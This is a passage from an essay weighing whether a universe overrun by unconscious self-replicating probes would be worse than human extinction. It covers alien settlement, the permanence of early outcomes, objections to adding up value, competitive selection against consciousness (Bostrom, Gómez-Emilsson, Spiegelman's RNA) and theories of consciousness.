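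The position of the horizon depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion. *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025) reports evidence that dark energy is changing over time, based on the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey of distant galaxies. The evidence is stronger than three sigma but below the five sigma that physicists usually require to announce a discovery. *Questioning Cosmic Acceleration with DESI* (Wang, 2025) finds that the expansion could already be slowing. If it kept slowing forever, the horizon would vanish and the reachable universe could be much larger.

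None of this depends on who launches the probes. Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, notes that the whole effort need require no more than one self-replicating spacecraft, because its copies can continue the expansion. This applies whether unconscious replicators launch it or people looking for somewhere to live.

### Why a takeover can be worse than extinction

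If humans simply died out, someone else might eventually take their place. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another of the *Better Futures* essays, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that if most other mammals survived us, another species would more likely than not become intelligent enough to rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Even if nothing on Earth did so, he gives about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe.

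Replicators that kept spreading would use up the matter from which new life might otherwise evolve, and they would occupy the galaxies that aliens might otherwise settle.

Let *W* be the value of the future humanity would have had, *p* the chance that someone else would take our place, and *s* the value of their future as a fraction of *W*. The expected loss from extinction is then *W*(1 − *ps*). A complete takeover reduces *p* to zero, so the expected loss is the whole of *W*. The table uses 50 per cent for each of MacAskill's two chances and an *s* of 1, on the assumption that the newcomers would do as well as we would.

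| Situation when humans disappear | Chance that nobody replaces them | Loss from extinction | Loss from takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other mammals survive, and aliens may exist | 25% | 0.25*W* | *W* |
| All life on Earth dies, and aliens may exist | 50% | 0.5*W* | *W* |
| Other mammals survive, but there are no aliens within reach | 50% | 0.5*W* | *W* |
| All life on Earth dies, and there are no aliens within reach | 100% | *W* | *W* |

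A takeover is four times as bad as extinction in the top row but only equally bad in the bottom row, because there nobody would otherwise have used the space that the replicators take.

The result also depends on *s*. Extinction would be as bad as a takeover if the newcomers' future would be worth nothing, but it could be a gain if their future would be better than ours. Baum suggests that much more advanced aliens might make better use of space and that humanity might do best to defer to them.

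We have little idea how many other civilisations there are. Olson (2015), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, reasons that expanding civilisations must be fairly rare, since otherwise one would probably have filled the Milky Way before we evolved. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) puts typical distances to such civilisations at around a billion light-years. Aliens that far away could reach us within a few billion years if they travelled at close to the speed of light, which is a short time compared with how long the stars will shine.

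The fact that we haven't seen any expanding civilisations is only weak evidence that none exist, because one expanding at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after the first light that could reveal it. In Olson's 2018 model, up to about 63 per cent of all galaxies could already be occupied. Even then, if civilisations expand at 90 per cent of the speed of light, the expected number visible to us is 1/0.9³ − 1, or about 0.37, and there is a 69 per cent chance of seeing none. Olson considers the 63 per cent limit plausible, but it is not his best guess, and he says the rate at which such civilisations appear is uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

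The forum post *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* estimates that other civilisations would take at least 84 per cent of the resources humanity left unclaimed. If their futures were as good as ours, extinction would destroy at most 16 per cent of *W*, and a takeover would be more than six times as bad. The estimate relies on evidential decision theory, in which your choice counts as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Many philosophers reject that theory, so the figure mainly shows how large the effect could be.

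The more civilisations there are within reach, the less is lost if humanity merely dies out, and the more replicators could ruin. The loss from a takeover could exceed *W* if the replicators destroyed young civilisations that humans would have left alone. But a powerful civilisation that was already expanding might stop them at its border and keep its territory.

A takeover doesn't have to use everything it controls. Olson imagines people who launch probes to keep the universe free of life. The probes use as few resources as possible and only stop others from settling. From a distance the result would look much like an untouched universe, but newcomers could no longer settle it. Goo that ate the Earth's living matter and never left the planet would be closer to an extinction event than to a takeover, because aliens could still settle everywhere else.

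### Whether early outcomes last

The loss from a takeover is this large only if the takeover is permanent. Many people suspect that whatever happens now will make no predictable difference in a million years, much as few decisions made in the Stone Age make a predictable difference today. They often treat extinction as the one exception. MacAskill describes their worry as the idea that our effects will "wash out", and he thinks people who hold it underestimate how much the future could differ from the past. Events could be unpredictable for a while and then settle into one lasting state, as a roulette ball bounces before it lands in a slot.

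He argues that familiar causes of change could disappear. Societies change because rulers die, children don't share all their parents' values, inventions disrupt the existing order, and outsiders invade. But people might stop ageing, or design their successors to agree with them. There might eventually be no major inventions left to make, and one power might control the whole world. A government could also use an artificial intelligence to enforce its constitution. It could store copies of the system in many places and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions hadn't drifted.

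Permanent control could be built up in stages. A regime that was secure for 10 years could use them to make itself secure for another 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. The first owners of star systems might keep them indefinitely if systems turned out to be much easier to defend than to capture.

Nobody has observed any of these mechanisms working for even a thousand years, and MacAskill isn't confident that they will. He estimates, from judgement rather than a model, that the variance in how good the future might be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control. Still, it is hard to be sure that none of the mechanisms would work, and even a modest chance of permanence would make early events important.

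Replicators can probably last more easily than governments, because they don't need anyone's continued agreement. Olson gives the example of a philosophy opposed to settling space that prevails for a thousand years and then briefly falls out of favour. If somebody launches a single self-replicating probe during the lapse, the universe ends up as it would have if the philosophy had never existed. Nobody at home could easily correct the mistake, because with fast probes, seven out of eight galaxies that the expansion eventually reaches will never be able to send a message back to the Milky Way.

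### How hard a near-best future is to reach

A mediocre future would also be a problem if it became permanent. Moorhouse and MacAskill define a *best feasible future* as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A *near-best* future has at least 90 per cent of that value, and a *mostly-great* future has at least half. They ask how many of the futures in which humanity survives would reach these levels if nobody seriously aimed for them.

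They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living at peace on an Earth whose natural environment has recovered. If value grows in proportion to resources, this future would fall far short of the best possible one, even though it sounds close to ideal. Even a splendid civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of what was possible, because it would leave the other galaxies unused.

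A future can also fall short in ways other than size. People might, for example, mistreat digital minds, tolerate too much suffering, or ban whatever turned out to be most valuable. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that such factors may multiply, so that a low score on one keeps the total low even if the others are high. In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores 0.034, while one better than 99.9 per cent scores about 0.48.

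An unconscious society is the extreme case. It might score close to 1 for knowledge, peace and use of resources, but if consciousness is one of the factors, its score of zero there makes its total value zero. The model assumes, but doesn't prove, that the factors multiply. If they were added instead, the unconscious society would keep most of its value.

Even if the target is narrow, people might aim at it and hit it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers wanted to build them. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* stresses that a future that misses the target, with only a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value, could still be far better than today's world, and that all the joy in it would be real.

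These essays therefore still rank the conscious future above the replicators, but they change how much we should expect to lose in a takeover. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and would then achieve 10 per cent of the best feasible value. The expected value is then 8 per cent of the best feasible. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 per cent, while doubling the quality of the future would raise it to 16 per cent. On these made-up figures, a person who worked only on preventing a takeover would neglect the larger opportunity.

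### Objections to adding it all up

Discounting is the most direct way to make the distant future matter less. If value loses 1 per cent of its weight with each year of delay, an endless stream of 1 unit a year is worth only 100 units. Under this discount rate, the billion-year future from the earlier example is worth 100 units and the thousand-year future about 10,000, which reverses their ranking.

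The term *h* already discounts for the risk that the future won't happen. The dispute is about whether to discount good and bad things that are certain to happen, merely because they happen later. One argument in favour is that we have special duties to those closest to us. Baum replies that where and when any of us was born is arbitrary, and that a pleasure is the same wherever it occurs. He also points out that an ethics that valued only what happens on Earth would give an astronaut's life no intrinsic value while she was in space. A discount rate of 1 per cent a year also implies, implausibly, that torture a thousand years from now would matter about 23,000 times less than the same torture today.

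Other critics doubt that value keeps growing in proportion to the number of good lives. If it does, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Few people would take that gamble. We could avoid this conclusion by setting an upper limit on value. For example, if *N* good lives are worth *N*/(*N* + 10^12), a trillion lives achieve half of the maximum value and 10^38 lives achieve nearly all of it. Bostrom's supercluster is then only about twice as good as a civilisation with a trillion lives in its whole history.

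Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that a ceiling on the value of the whole universe probably wouldn't help. The universe is so large that it may well contain vast numbers of other beings, in which case anything humanity did would move us only a tiny way along the curve relating value to resources. Such a short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight, so value would again grow almost in proportion to resources. The ceiling would have to apply to the difference that *humanity* makes, and they think such views have serious problems of their own.

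An infinite universe makes the comparison harder. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, argues that on standard physics the universe may well be infinite and contain infinitely many near-duplicates of each of us. If so, its total happiness and total suffering are probably both infinite, and losing 20 billion galaxies changes neither. Even comparing only the parts of the universe that a takeover affects may give no definite sum, because he thinks most actions plausibly have infinitely many good and bad effects. There is no generally accepted solution. Most people would still say that it matters whether replicators kill everyone on Earth, which suggests that the problem lies in the method of adding up happiness and suffering.

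Believing these sums could also lead people to act immorally. A column in Common Dreams (2021) warns that a vast future can make present problems shrink to almost nothing while seeming to justify anything that helps humanity spread beyond the Earth. It compares this to how Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of the goal of history to justify their crimes. Olson similarly fears that small, secretive groups racing to launch the first probes might think that gaining millions of galaxies justified violence on one planet. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who treats the sums as permission. It doesn't affect the ranking, because a person can think a takeover would be enormously bad and still believe that some acts are wrong even if they would prevent it.

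Some people feel that a short, excellent history could be complete. Moynihan, in *The bookends of time*, holds that being finite gives our lives meaning. Another thousand chapters wouldn't improve a novel, and perhaps a civilisation that had loved, discovered and created enough would lose nothing by ending. On this view, a thousand excellent years could be better than a billion dull ones, even if the dull years contain more value in total.

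The comparison with a novel works best when the story reaches its own ending. If replicators overran a civilisation in the middle of its history, it would be more like burning a half-written manuscript. It is also hard to say when a history has had enough good years, since the people who might live in the next century would presumably find their lives as worthwhile as their ancestors found theirs. Even if human history were complete, the replicators would keep spreading into places where the histories of other species might have barely started.

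## How competition could select for unconscious replicators

Competition could produce a universe of unconscious replicators even if nobody wanted one. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future *evolutionary* if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. On this account, farming was an earlier case, since it spread through competitive pressure and not because anyone decided that the world should farm. The same kind of pressure could end a good future if beings with happy lives needed more resources to copy themselves than unconscious replicators did.

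### Eyes in a dark cave

Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, gives the example of fish living in a cave with no light. Suppose some have slightly smaller eyes than others and pass this on to their young. Food is short, so a fish that puts energy into eyes it can't use has less left for eggs. Fish with smaller eyes therefore leave more young on average in each generation. Sotala thinks the population would be blind within a few thousand years at most.

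Each part of the story matters. If the fish were identical, there would be nothing to select. If the young didn't resemble their parents, success in one generation wouldn't carry over to the next. With unlimited food, a fish could support both its eyes and its eggs. If a little light reached the cave, eyes might help a fish find enough extra food to sustain them, but eyes that brought in one extra meal a week would still disappear if they used two meals' worth of energy.

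Blackmore (2014) argues in *Memes, tremes and the future of consciousness* that evolution needs only information that is copied with variation and selection. She counts songs, stories and skills as replicators alongside genes, and suggests that machines that copied, varied and selected digital information without human help would start a third evolutionary process.

The argument from blind fish to unconscious replicators also assumes that consciousness, like an eye in a cave, is more of a burden than a benefit. The theory of evolution alone doesn't establish this, and the assumption may well be false if consciousness is useful. A related assumption is that *caring* about how anyone feels is more of a burden than a benefit. The two are easy to confuse, but competition could remove all concern for suffering without removing the suffering.

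### Bostrom's outsourcers and drudges

Bostrom's two scenarios in *The Future of Human Evolution* both involve uploads, which are minds that run as software after someone has scanned a brain in enough detail. In the first, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to rented modules. A firm that sells arithmetic to a billion customers can afford to develop a better module than any one mind could, and an upload that rents it no longer has to run its own. Bostrom compares uploads that insist on doing their own thinking to hobbyists who grow their own vegetables. They may enjoy it, but they are less efficient and lose ground to uploads that rent modules. Eventually the modules do all the thinking, and no conscious minds remain.

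Most people would presumably stop before handing over the last of their minds, since they wouldn't be around to benefit. But if even one in a thousand went on, and what remained needed less to run than its competitors, its copies could still end up with most of the resources.

Bostrom accepts that whole minds might outcompete dismantled ones, because the most efficient arrangement might be a bundle of abilities about the size of a human mind. Something like us would then keep its place in the economy. But he sees no good reason to be confident of this. Our mental organisation may be the best that neurons allow, and software needn't have the same limits.

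In the second scenario the workers stay conscious but stop enjoying themselves. As in Hanson's software economy, the minds that earn the most are copied the most, and humour, dancing and friendship take up computer time that could go to earning. Bostrom accepts that a taste for such things helped our ancestors to reproduce, but questions whether it will keep helping. In a passage that Sotala quotes, he suggests that fitness might come from "nothing but non-stop high-intensity drudgery" to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

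People may have evolved music and jokes partly to show off, much as peacocks evolved their tails. Future minds might also need to show off, which offers some hope that they would keep such activities. But an upload could perhaps prove its ability more easily by letting a customer inspect its code or try out a copy.

Both scenarios eliminate what Bostrom calls *eudaemonic agents*, which remain conscious and do things that are worthwhile in themselves. Only the first ends in a society without conscious beings, but the second could be worse if the drudgery is unpleasant enough.

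### Progress so far

Evolution has gone from microbes to people who enjoy music, which might suggest that it tends towards better things. One commenter on Sotala's essay argued similarly that human development has so far gone in the opposite direction to the decline the essay predicts.

Bostrom objects that this record suffers from a selection effect, because only planets where thinking beings evolved have anyone to record their history. If microbes gave rise to thinking beings on only one planet in a billion, those beings would still look back on a history that led step by step to them, just as they would if it happened on every planet. Our own past is therefore weak evidence of how likely evolution was to produce us. Even if it was likely, the conditions that made it so might not last.

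The objection is strongest for the history that led up to observers. It doesn't explain why life has since improved for many of them, as it did when most of the world abolished slavery, because observers would have existed either way. That progress is some evidence for optimism, but it is recent, and Bostrom gives a separate reason to think the present is a poor guide to the future.

He calls present human life an evolutionary disequilibrium because our desires evolved in conditions that no longer hold, and selection hasn't caught up. People in rich countries use contraception and have far fewer children than they could feed. If men's desires were adapted to the modern world, they would be eager to donate sperm. Suppose that one person in 10,000 has a strong wish for a large family, passes it on to every child, and leaves twice as many descendants per generation as everyone else. Such people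 would be the majority after 14 generations, or about 350 years. Real families don't pass on their wishes so reliably, but the example shows how quickly a population could change once some lineages prioritized reproduction.

If Bostrom is right, people can spend so much of their lives on things other than reproduction because selection is slow. Selection would be much faster among minds that could copy themselves in an afternoon.

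### Choosing the system that feels worse

Gómez-Emilsson puts the argument in mathematical form by asking how an agent would choose a system to do some task. The system might be a brain, a computer or anything else that turns inputs into outputs. He writes *e*(*o*|*i*,*s*,*c*) for the efficiency with which system *s* produces output *o* from input *i* under physical constraints *c*, such as the available energy and the temperature. Together with the valence *v*(*s*|*i*), this gives the agent's utility for one task:

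*U*(*e*(*o*|*i*,*s*,*c*), *v*(*s*|*i*)).

A pure replicator's *U* does not depend on *v*. Since a system will receive many inputs, the agent multiplies the utility for each input by that input's probability, adds the results, and picks the system with the highest total.

Gómez-Emilsson does not specify the form of *U*. The simplest choice is *U* = *e* + *λv*, where *λ* is how much the agent cares about feelings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent must choose between systems A and B, which do routine jobs nine times out of ten and deal with an emergency the rest of the time.

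| | Probability | A's efficiency | A's valence | B's efficiency | B's valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine job | 0.9 | 101 | +2 | 102 | −1 |
| Emergency | 0.1 | 91 | −8 | 92 | −11 |
| Weighted average | | 100 | +1 | 101 | −2 |

A pure replicator has *λ* = 0, so it scores A at 100 and B at 101 and chooses B, the system that suffers. An altruist with *λ* = 1 scores A at 101 and B at 99 and chooses A. The two systems tie when *λ* is one third. An agent that cared a little, with *λ* = 0.2, would score A at 100.2 and B at 100.6 and also choose B. Competition over this one task would therefore penalise only agents that cared enough to choose A. Over many tasks, though, even slight concern would sometimes change an agent's choice and reduce its replication.

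The formula does not require the efficient system to be unconscious. The pure replicator would still choose B if B felt nothing and its efficiency were unchanged, but it would choose a blissful system if that were the most efficient. The model is an argument that competition favours indifference to experience. It supports the conclusion that competition favours unconscious replicators only if the most efficient way of getting things done involves no experience.

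### A small advantage over many generations

Suppose that each agent's resources grow in proportion to the efficiency of the systems it uses. The indifferent agent and its copies then gain about 1 per cent on the altruist and its copies in every generation. If *R*₀ is the ratio of indifferent to altruistic resources at the start, the ratio after *n* generations is

*R*ₙ = *R*₀ × 1.01^*n*.

If the two sides start equal, the indifferent side has 2.7 times as much as the altruists after 100 generations and about 21,000 times as much after 1,000. If it starts with only a millionth as much, it catches up after about 1,390 generations. That would take nearly 35,000 years at 25 years per generation, but less than four years for software that copied itself once a day.

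The altruists can lose share even while their resources grow. Suppose they start with half of all resources and grow them by 1 per cent per generation, while their rivals' grow by about 2 per cent. After 1,000 generations, the altruists have 21,000 times what they began with, but their share has fallen to about 0.005 per cent.

Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted. In the first, their share of all resources keeps shrinking, though they may be as numerous and rich as ever. In the second, their numbers and resources decline in absolute terms, eventually to nothing. The altruists in the example are outcompeted only in the first sense. They might live very well for as long as their rivals left them alone, and the loss would be the good lives that other people could have lived with the resources the rivals had taken.

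But the first kind of defeat can lead to the second. Growth must stop when the available matter and energy run out, and from then on a shrinking share means shrinking resources. The altruists would also depend on neighbours 21,000 times as rich respecting their property. Whether those neighbours would do so matters enormously to anyone living among them, but the growth formula doesn't cover it.

### Spiegelman's shrinking RNA

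The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues saw an RNA molecule lose what it didn't need. They worked with Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria and carries its genes on a strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. In nature, the strand has to enter a bacterium and supply instructions for a protein coat and for replicase, the enzyme that copies it. In the experiment reported in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman, 1967), they put the RNA in a test tube with ready-made replicase and the building blocks of more RNA. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and they continued for 74 transfers.

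A short strand takes less time to copy than a long one, so short strands leave more copies before the next transfer. The experimenters kept selecting for fast copying by cutting the time between transfers in stages from 20 minutes to 5. After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer produced RNA that could infect bacteria. By the 74th, the strands were only 17 per cent as long as the original. The RNA was producing new material 2.6 times as fast as the original, so new strands were appearing about 15 times as fast.

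Popular accounts are more dramatic. Sotala describes a strand of 4,500 nucleotides (the units of RNA) shrinking to 220 in 74 generations, and a scholarly review, *Viruses and Evolution*, describes 4,217 shrinking to 218. The original paper counts transfers, not generations. Each transfer moved 0.02 millilitres out of 0.25, so the RNA had to multiply by 12.5 in each tube to keep up its numbers. That takes between three and four doublings per transfer, or roughly 270 over the whole experiment.

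The original paper does not count nucleotides either. Two years later, *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules* (Levisohn and Spiegelman, 1969) stated that the RNA had kept 550 of 3,600 nucleotides. The National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969* gives a reduction from 3,300 to 470. Both pairs imply a loss of about 85 per cent, close to the 83 per cent in the first report, while the popular figures imply 95 per cent. The number 220 may come from a different molecule. *Nucleotide sequence of microvariant RNA* (Mills, Kramer and colleagues, 1975) mentions an RNA of that length as a product of the replicase itself, which can make RNA without an added strand to copy.

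The experiment shows that selection for fast copying can quickly strip a replicator of abilities it once depended on. But the RNA could do without those abilities only because the experimenters supplied it with replicase. The shortened RNA could no longer direct the making of virus particles, which the virus needs to get from one bacterium to the next and find more replicase. Replicators spreading through a galaxy would have nobody to supply them. They would have to find raw materials, repair themselves and deal with rivals, so they might need to be much more complicated than the shortened RNA.

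According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the RNA lost all three of its genes but kept the sequence that the replicase recognises. If minds evolved in a similar way, consciousness might be lost, as the genes were, or it might be indispensable, as that sequence was. We can't tell which from Spiegelman's experiment, because the RNA was never conscious.

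Under other conditions, selection changed the molecules in ways other than shortening them. Levisohn and Spiegelman ran the reaction with very little of one of the four building blocks and obtained a variant that was no shorter than an earlier one but doubled faster under that scarcity, in 1.16 minutes compared with 1.81. They later obtained a variant that resisted a chemical that slows copying. According to the National Library of Medicine, Spiegelman concluded that selection could have pushed such molecules towards greater length and complexity long before there were cells.

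Parasites can have a similar effect. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, studied computer models in which replicators copy one another. Short parasites appeared almost immediately and spread because they were quick to copy. The replicators became shorter too, but then evolved a way to slow copying, which reduced the parasites' advantage. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* cites experiments on real RNA that showed another defence, in which cell-like compartments limited the spread of parasites and so kept the hosts going.

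Competition can therefore make things more complicated as well as simpler. This makes a universe of simple goo seem less likely, but it doesn't show that the winners would be conscious, because a complicated winner could still be one of Bostrom's unconscious societies.

### Where the argument can fail

Bostrom claims only that we can't rule out his two scenarios. Gómez-Emilsson goes further and thinks that, by default, the distant future will probably contain nothing but pure replicators unless a *singleton* forms early. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. Bostrom's weaker claim is much easier to defend, because several steps in the argument could fail.

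Selection may be too weak for unconscious replicators to take over. If a civilisation's members lived for a million years and seldom copied themselves, even a large advantage would take a very long time to matter. New types can also die out by chance while they are rare. A standard result in population genetics is that a single newcomer with a 1 per cent advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance of leaving a lasting line of descendants. But the same type can arise repeatedly, and after 50 independent arrivals there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one has established itself. Weak selection is therefore more likely to delay a takeover than to prevent one, although conditions might change during a long delay and the advantage might disappear.

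Copying may be too accurate to give selection much new variation to act on. A civilisation could compare each copy of a program with the original and delete any that differed, which animals can't do with their young. If one copy in 10^15 slipped through with a change, a population that made 10^12 copies would have about a one in a thousand chance of producing even one changed copy. This accuracy protects a happy population only if no indifferent lineage already exists, since that lineage could copy itself just as accurately. It also doesn't stop people from deliberately changing their own minds or machines, which is how Bostrom's outsourcers begin.

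While resources are plentiful, people can spend time singing and playing even if their rivals are growing faster. But exponential growth uses up a surplus quickly, even in space. The volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of the time it has been travelling. Between year 100 and year 10,000 of an expansion at constant speed, this volume increases by a factor of a million. Over the same period, a population growing by 1 per cent a year would increase by a factor of more than 10^42 if nothing stopped it. The surplus can last only if every lineage limits its growth, because a single one that doesn't will start to use it up.

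Growing faster may also be less of an advantage than it seems. Joe Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, from July 2025, asks whether good values have inherent disadvantages in competition. One commenter on the talk thought it perhaps 80 per cent likely that defenders would have the advantage in space. If so, "locusts", or competitors that care only about expanding, couldn't easily take what others already held, and the commenter guessed that they would reduce the value of the future by about 20 per cent on average. Nobody has experience of such conflicts, so these numbers are weak evidence. Assadi also lists a strong advantage for defence among the conditions that could stop competitive pressure, along with world government and close cooperation between powers.

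Cooperation may also give an agent a competitive advantage. Gómez-Emilsson's conclusion holds only if an agent's chances of reproducing don't depend on its altruism. In the example with two systems, the indifferent agent was ahead by 101 to 100. If the altruists refused to trade with anyone who used suffering systems, and this reduced the indifferent agent's output by 2 per cent, that agent would drop to about 99 and fall behind.

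Gómez-Emilsson considers this possibility but doubts that it would last. Competition might produce more efficient agents in a similar environment elsewhere that didn't reward altruists, and those agents could then invade and destroy whatever was rewarding altruism. His worry depends on such a place existing and on its inhabitants becoming strong enough before anyone stopped them. That seems avoidable on one closely watched planet but is harder to dismiss across billions of galaxies.

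Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, argues that human values came out of Malthusian competition, in which populations grow until resources run short. Our ancestors faced hard competition for most of their history, and it gave them friendship and a sense of fairness as well as greed. So competition does not always destroy what we value. But altruists benefit from cooperation because of how they behave, and an unconscious system might behave the same way. For example, the cells of a human body cooperate more closely than any group of people, though few people think individual cells feel anything.

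## Whether successful replicators would be conscious

Competition may favour minds that don't care how anyone feels, but those minds could still have feelings. A universe full of them might then be very valuable, or far worse than an empty one. Whether they would feel anything depends on what consciousness is, which nobody has settled. Gómez-Emilsson sorts theories of consciousness by whether they base it on what a system does, the algorithm it runs, or its physical make-up. The same replicator can count as conscious under one theory but not another.

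### Consciousness as information processing

The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and using a rulebook to write sensible replies to questions in Chinese. To judge whether the room was in pain, a behaviourist, who ties mental states to inputs and outputs, would consider only whether it could produce "I'm in pain" at the right moments. By that standard, a replicator that acted enough like a suffering animal would be suffering, however it worked inside.

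Functionalists identify consciousness with certain kinds of information processing, so they usually deny that the room is conscious if its rulebook is just an enormous list of stored answers. Goo that repeats a fixed building routine does little processing of those kinds, but a replicator that has to cross between stars needs to do much more. In *Consciousness and Competition*, a Forethought podcast interview, Carlsmith says that real locusts and cancers are poor models for the winners of a long competition, because they are short-sighted and don't build spaceships. He expects the winners to be superintelligent and to understand the universe very well, but says they might not be conscious.

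According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. Replicators that had to plan, repair themselves and deal with rivals might need something similar. Even Bostrom's assemblies of rented modules might each have a shared workspace, in which case his society would contain consciousness. But other ways of coordinating modules may take fewer resources, and competition would favour them.

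Carlsmith uses a thought experiment to support the idea that machines can be conscious. Suppose you found that your brain was a computer made of gold, and engineers could run the same algorithm on silver. If they replaced the gold parts with silver ones, one at a time, you would behave as before and go on saying that you were conscious. Whatever process you use to check that you are conscious would also run on silver, and no step tests for gold. And if aliens had built you and tossed a coin to choose the metal, it would be strange to think you were conscious only because of how the coin landed.

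Carlsmith admits that real brains may not be computers in this sense. Cells get their energy from a molecule called ATP, and replacing it with another molecule might mean redesigning much of the brain. There is also the old objection that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. He takes both points seriously, but thinks people are far too quick to conclude from them that only biological systems can be conscious.

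Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only machines that run the same algorithm as a conscious brain. Replicators could solve the same problems with a different algorithm, and we can't infer from the silver brain whether they would feel anything. Gómez-Emilsson adds that there may be no definite answer to which algorithm a physical system is running. If so, a functionalist may have to accept that whether some replicators are conscious has no definite answer either.

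### Consciousness as a physical property

Gómez-Emilsson also presents a view he calls non-materialist physicalism. Physics describes how matter behaves, and on this view experience is what matter is in itself. Two machines could then run the same algorithm while only one was conscious, and a pure replicator would use whichever took fewer resources to run.

But then it seems lucky that evolution gave us the conscious kind of brain. Defenders of the view can answer that experience does useful computing. The philosopher David Pearce has a specific but very speculative proposal of this sort, which he calls bizarre. It starts from the binding problem. When you watch a red ball bounce, different groups of neurons process its colour, shape and movement, yet you have a single experience of the ball. Pearce suggests that these groups are joined by quantum coherence, so that they share one quantum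 state and act as a unit.

Gómez-Emilsson suggests that coherent states might solve some problems with less energy than ordinary computing, especially problems with many constraints that must be satisfied together. That could explain why brains evolved to be conscious. The proposal also implies that digital computers can't have more than trivial experience, so replicators running on ordinary chips would feel little or nothing. They might lose to rivals with conscious hardware, but only if the hardware's advantage on those problems outweighed the resources needed to build and run it.

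There is no good evidence for any of this. Nobody has found coherence on the necessary scale in a brain, and brains are warm, so collisions between molecules quickly destroy it. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such states in the brain would last at most about 10^-13 seconds, while neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Pearce's theory allows for very brief states, but it has to explain how something that lasts a ten-billionth as long as a neuron's signal could affect what the neuron does. Gómez-Emilsson says the theory seems "exceedingly unlikely" on its face, but he thinks it deserves attention because experiments could refute its predictions.

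### Experience with no effects

Consciousness might have no effects, as epiphenomenalists believe. Bidner and Francois (2021), in *The Evolution of Consciousness*, observe that our inner lives may be our most valuable possessions, but that this value has "precisely zero purchase on evolution". Natural selection can favour experience only if it helps a creature survive or reproduce.

Even if consciousness has no effects, it could evolve as a by-product of something useful, just as the sound of a heartbeat is a by-product of pumping blood. If experience accompanies some kinds of processing in this way, replicators that needed that processing would be conscious, but they would lose consciousness if they switched to a substitute without experience.

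Epiphenomenalism is a poor basis for the fear that competition will eliminate consciousness as a burden. Using energy is an effect, so an experience that had no effects couldn't waste any. The burden would have to be the machinery that produces the experience, and competition would remove that machinery only if replicators could do the same work with fewer resources without it.

William James argued in 1890 that feelings affect behavior. Burns hurt, and food tastes good when we are hungry. If feelings had no effects, we would have survived just as well if burns had felt delightful, as long as we still pulled our hands away from the fire, and the match between what feels good and what helps us would be a coincidence. This is a fairly good reason to think that pleasure and pain help guide behavior in animals, but it is much weaker evidence about replicators, which might guide their behavior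 in other ways.

### Whether pleasure or suffering would be useful

Gómez-Emilsson points out that evolution has produced only a limited range of brains, because each new design had to come from the genes already available. Pleasure and pain were useful within that range. A fully optimised mind might not need consciousness, or might use it far more powerfully than we do.

His very lucky universe, where only pleasant experience gives a computational advantage, is one extreme. In the unluckiest universe, only unpleasant experience does, and every being eventually either feels nothing or becomes a piece of "dolorium", his word for something that suffers. He says that if we live in that universe, we should all conspire to stop evolution or find a way to turn it off. He thinks it much more likely that pleasure works best for some tasks and pain for others. There might also be several stable ecosystems,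 each using experience differently.

If so, it would help to know in advance which tasks favour pleasure, because a society could then encourage the technologies and cultures that depend on them. Gómez-Emilsson warns that finding out could also be extremely dangerous. He doesn't say why, but one danger is that a ruthless competitor could use the same findings to get work done through suffering.

Functionalists often connect pleasure and pain with reinforcement learning, in which a program receives numerical rewards and learns to act in ways that bring higher ones. Suppose it values a course of action by adding up the rewards it expects,

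*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …,

where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Adding a constant *c* to every reward raises the value of every course of action by *c*/(1 − *γ*). If *c* is 10 and *γ* is 0.9, everything rises by 100, so the best course of action is still the best. A program whose rewards run from −10 to 0 would therefore choose exactly as it would if they ran from 0 to 10.

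If positive rewards are pleasant and negative ones painful, which is a very large assumption, we still can't infer from the usefulness of rewards whether replicators would be happy. Only the differences between rewards affect what the program does, so replicators could have any mixture of pleasure and pain, including only pleasure or only pain.

The calculation changes if the program can shut itself down and gets a reward of zero for doing so. A program that expected only negative rewards would then shut itself down, and its line would die out. Selection could still produce replicators that always suffered, but they would need something to keep them running, such as an even larger penalty for shutting down. This requirement offers little reassurance, because fear of death does much the same for animals.

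### Play and consciousness as displays

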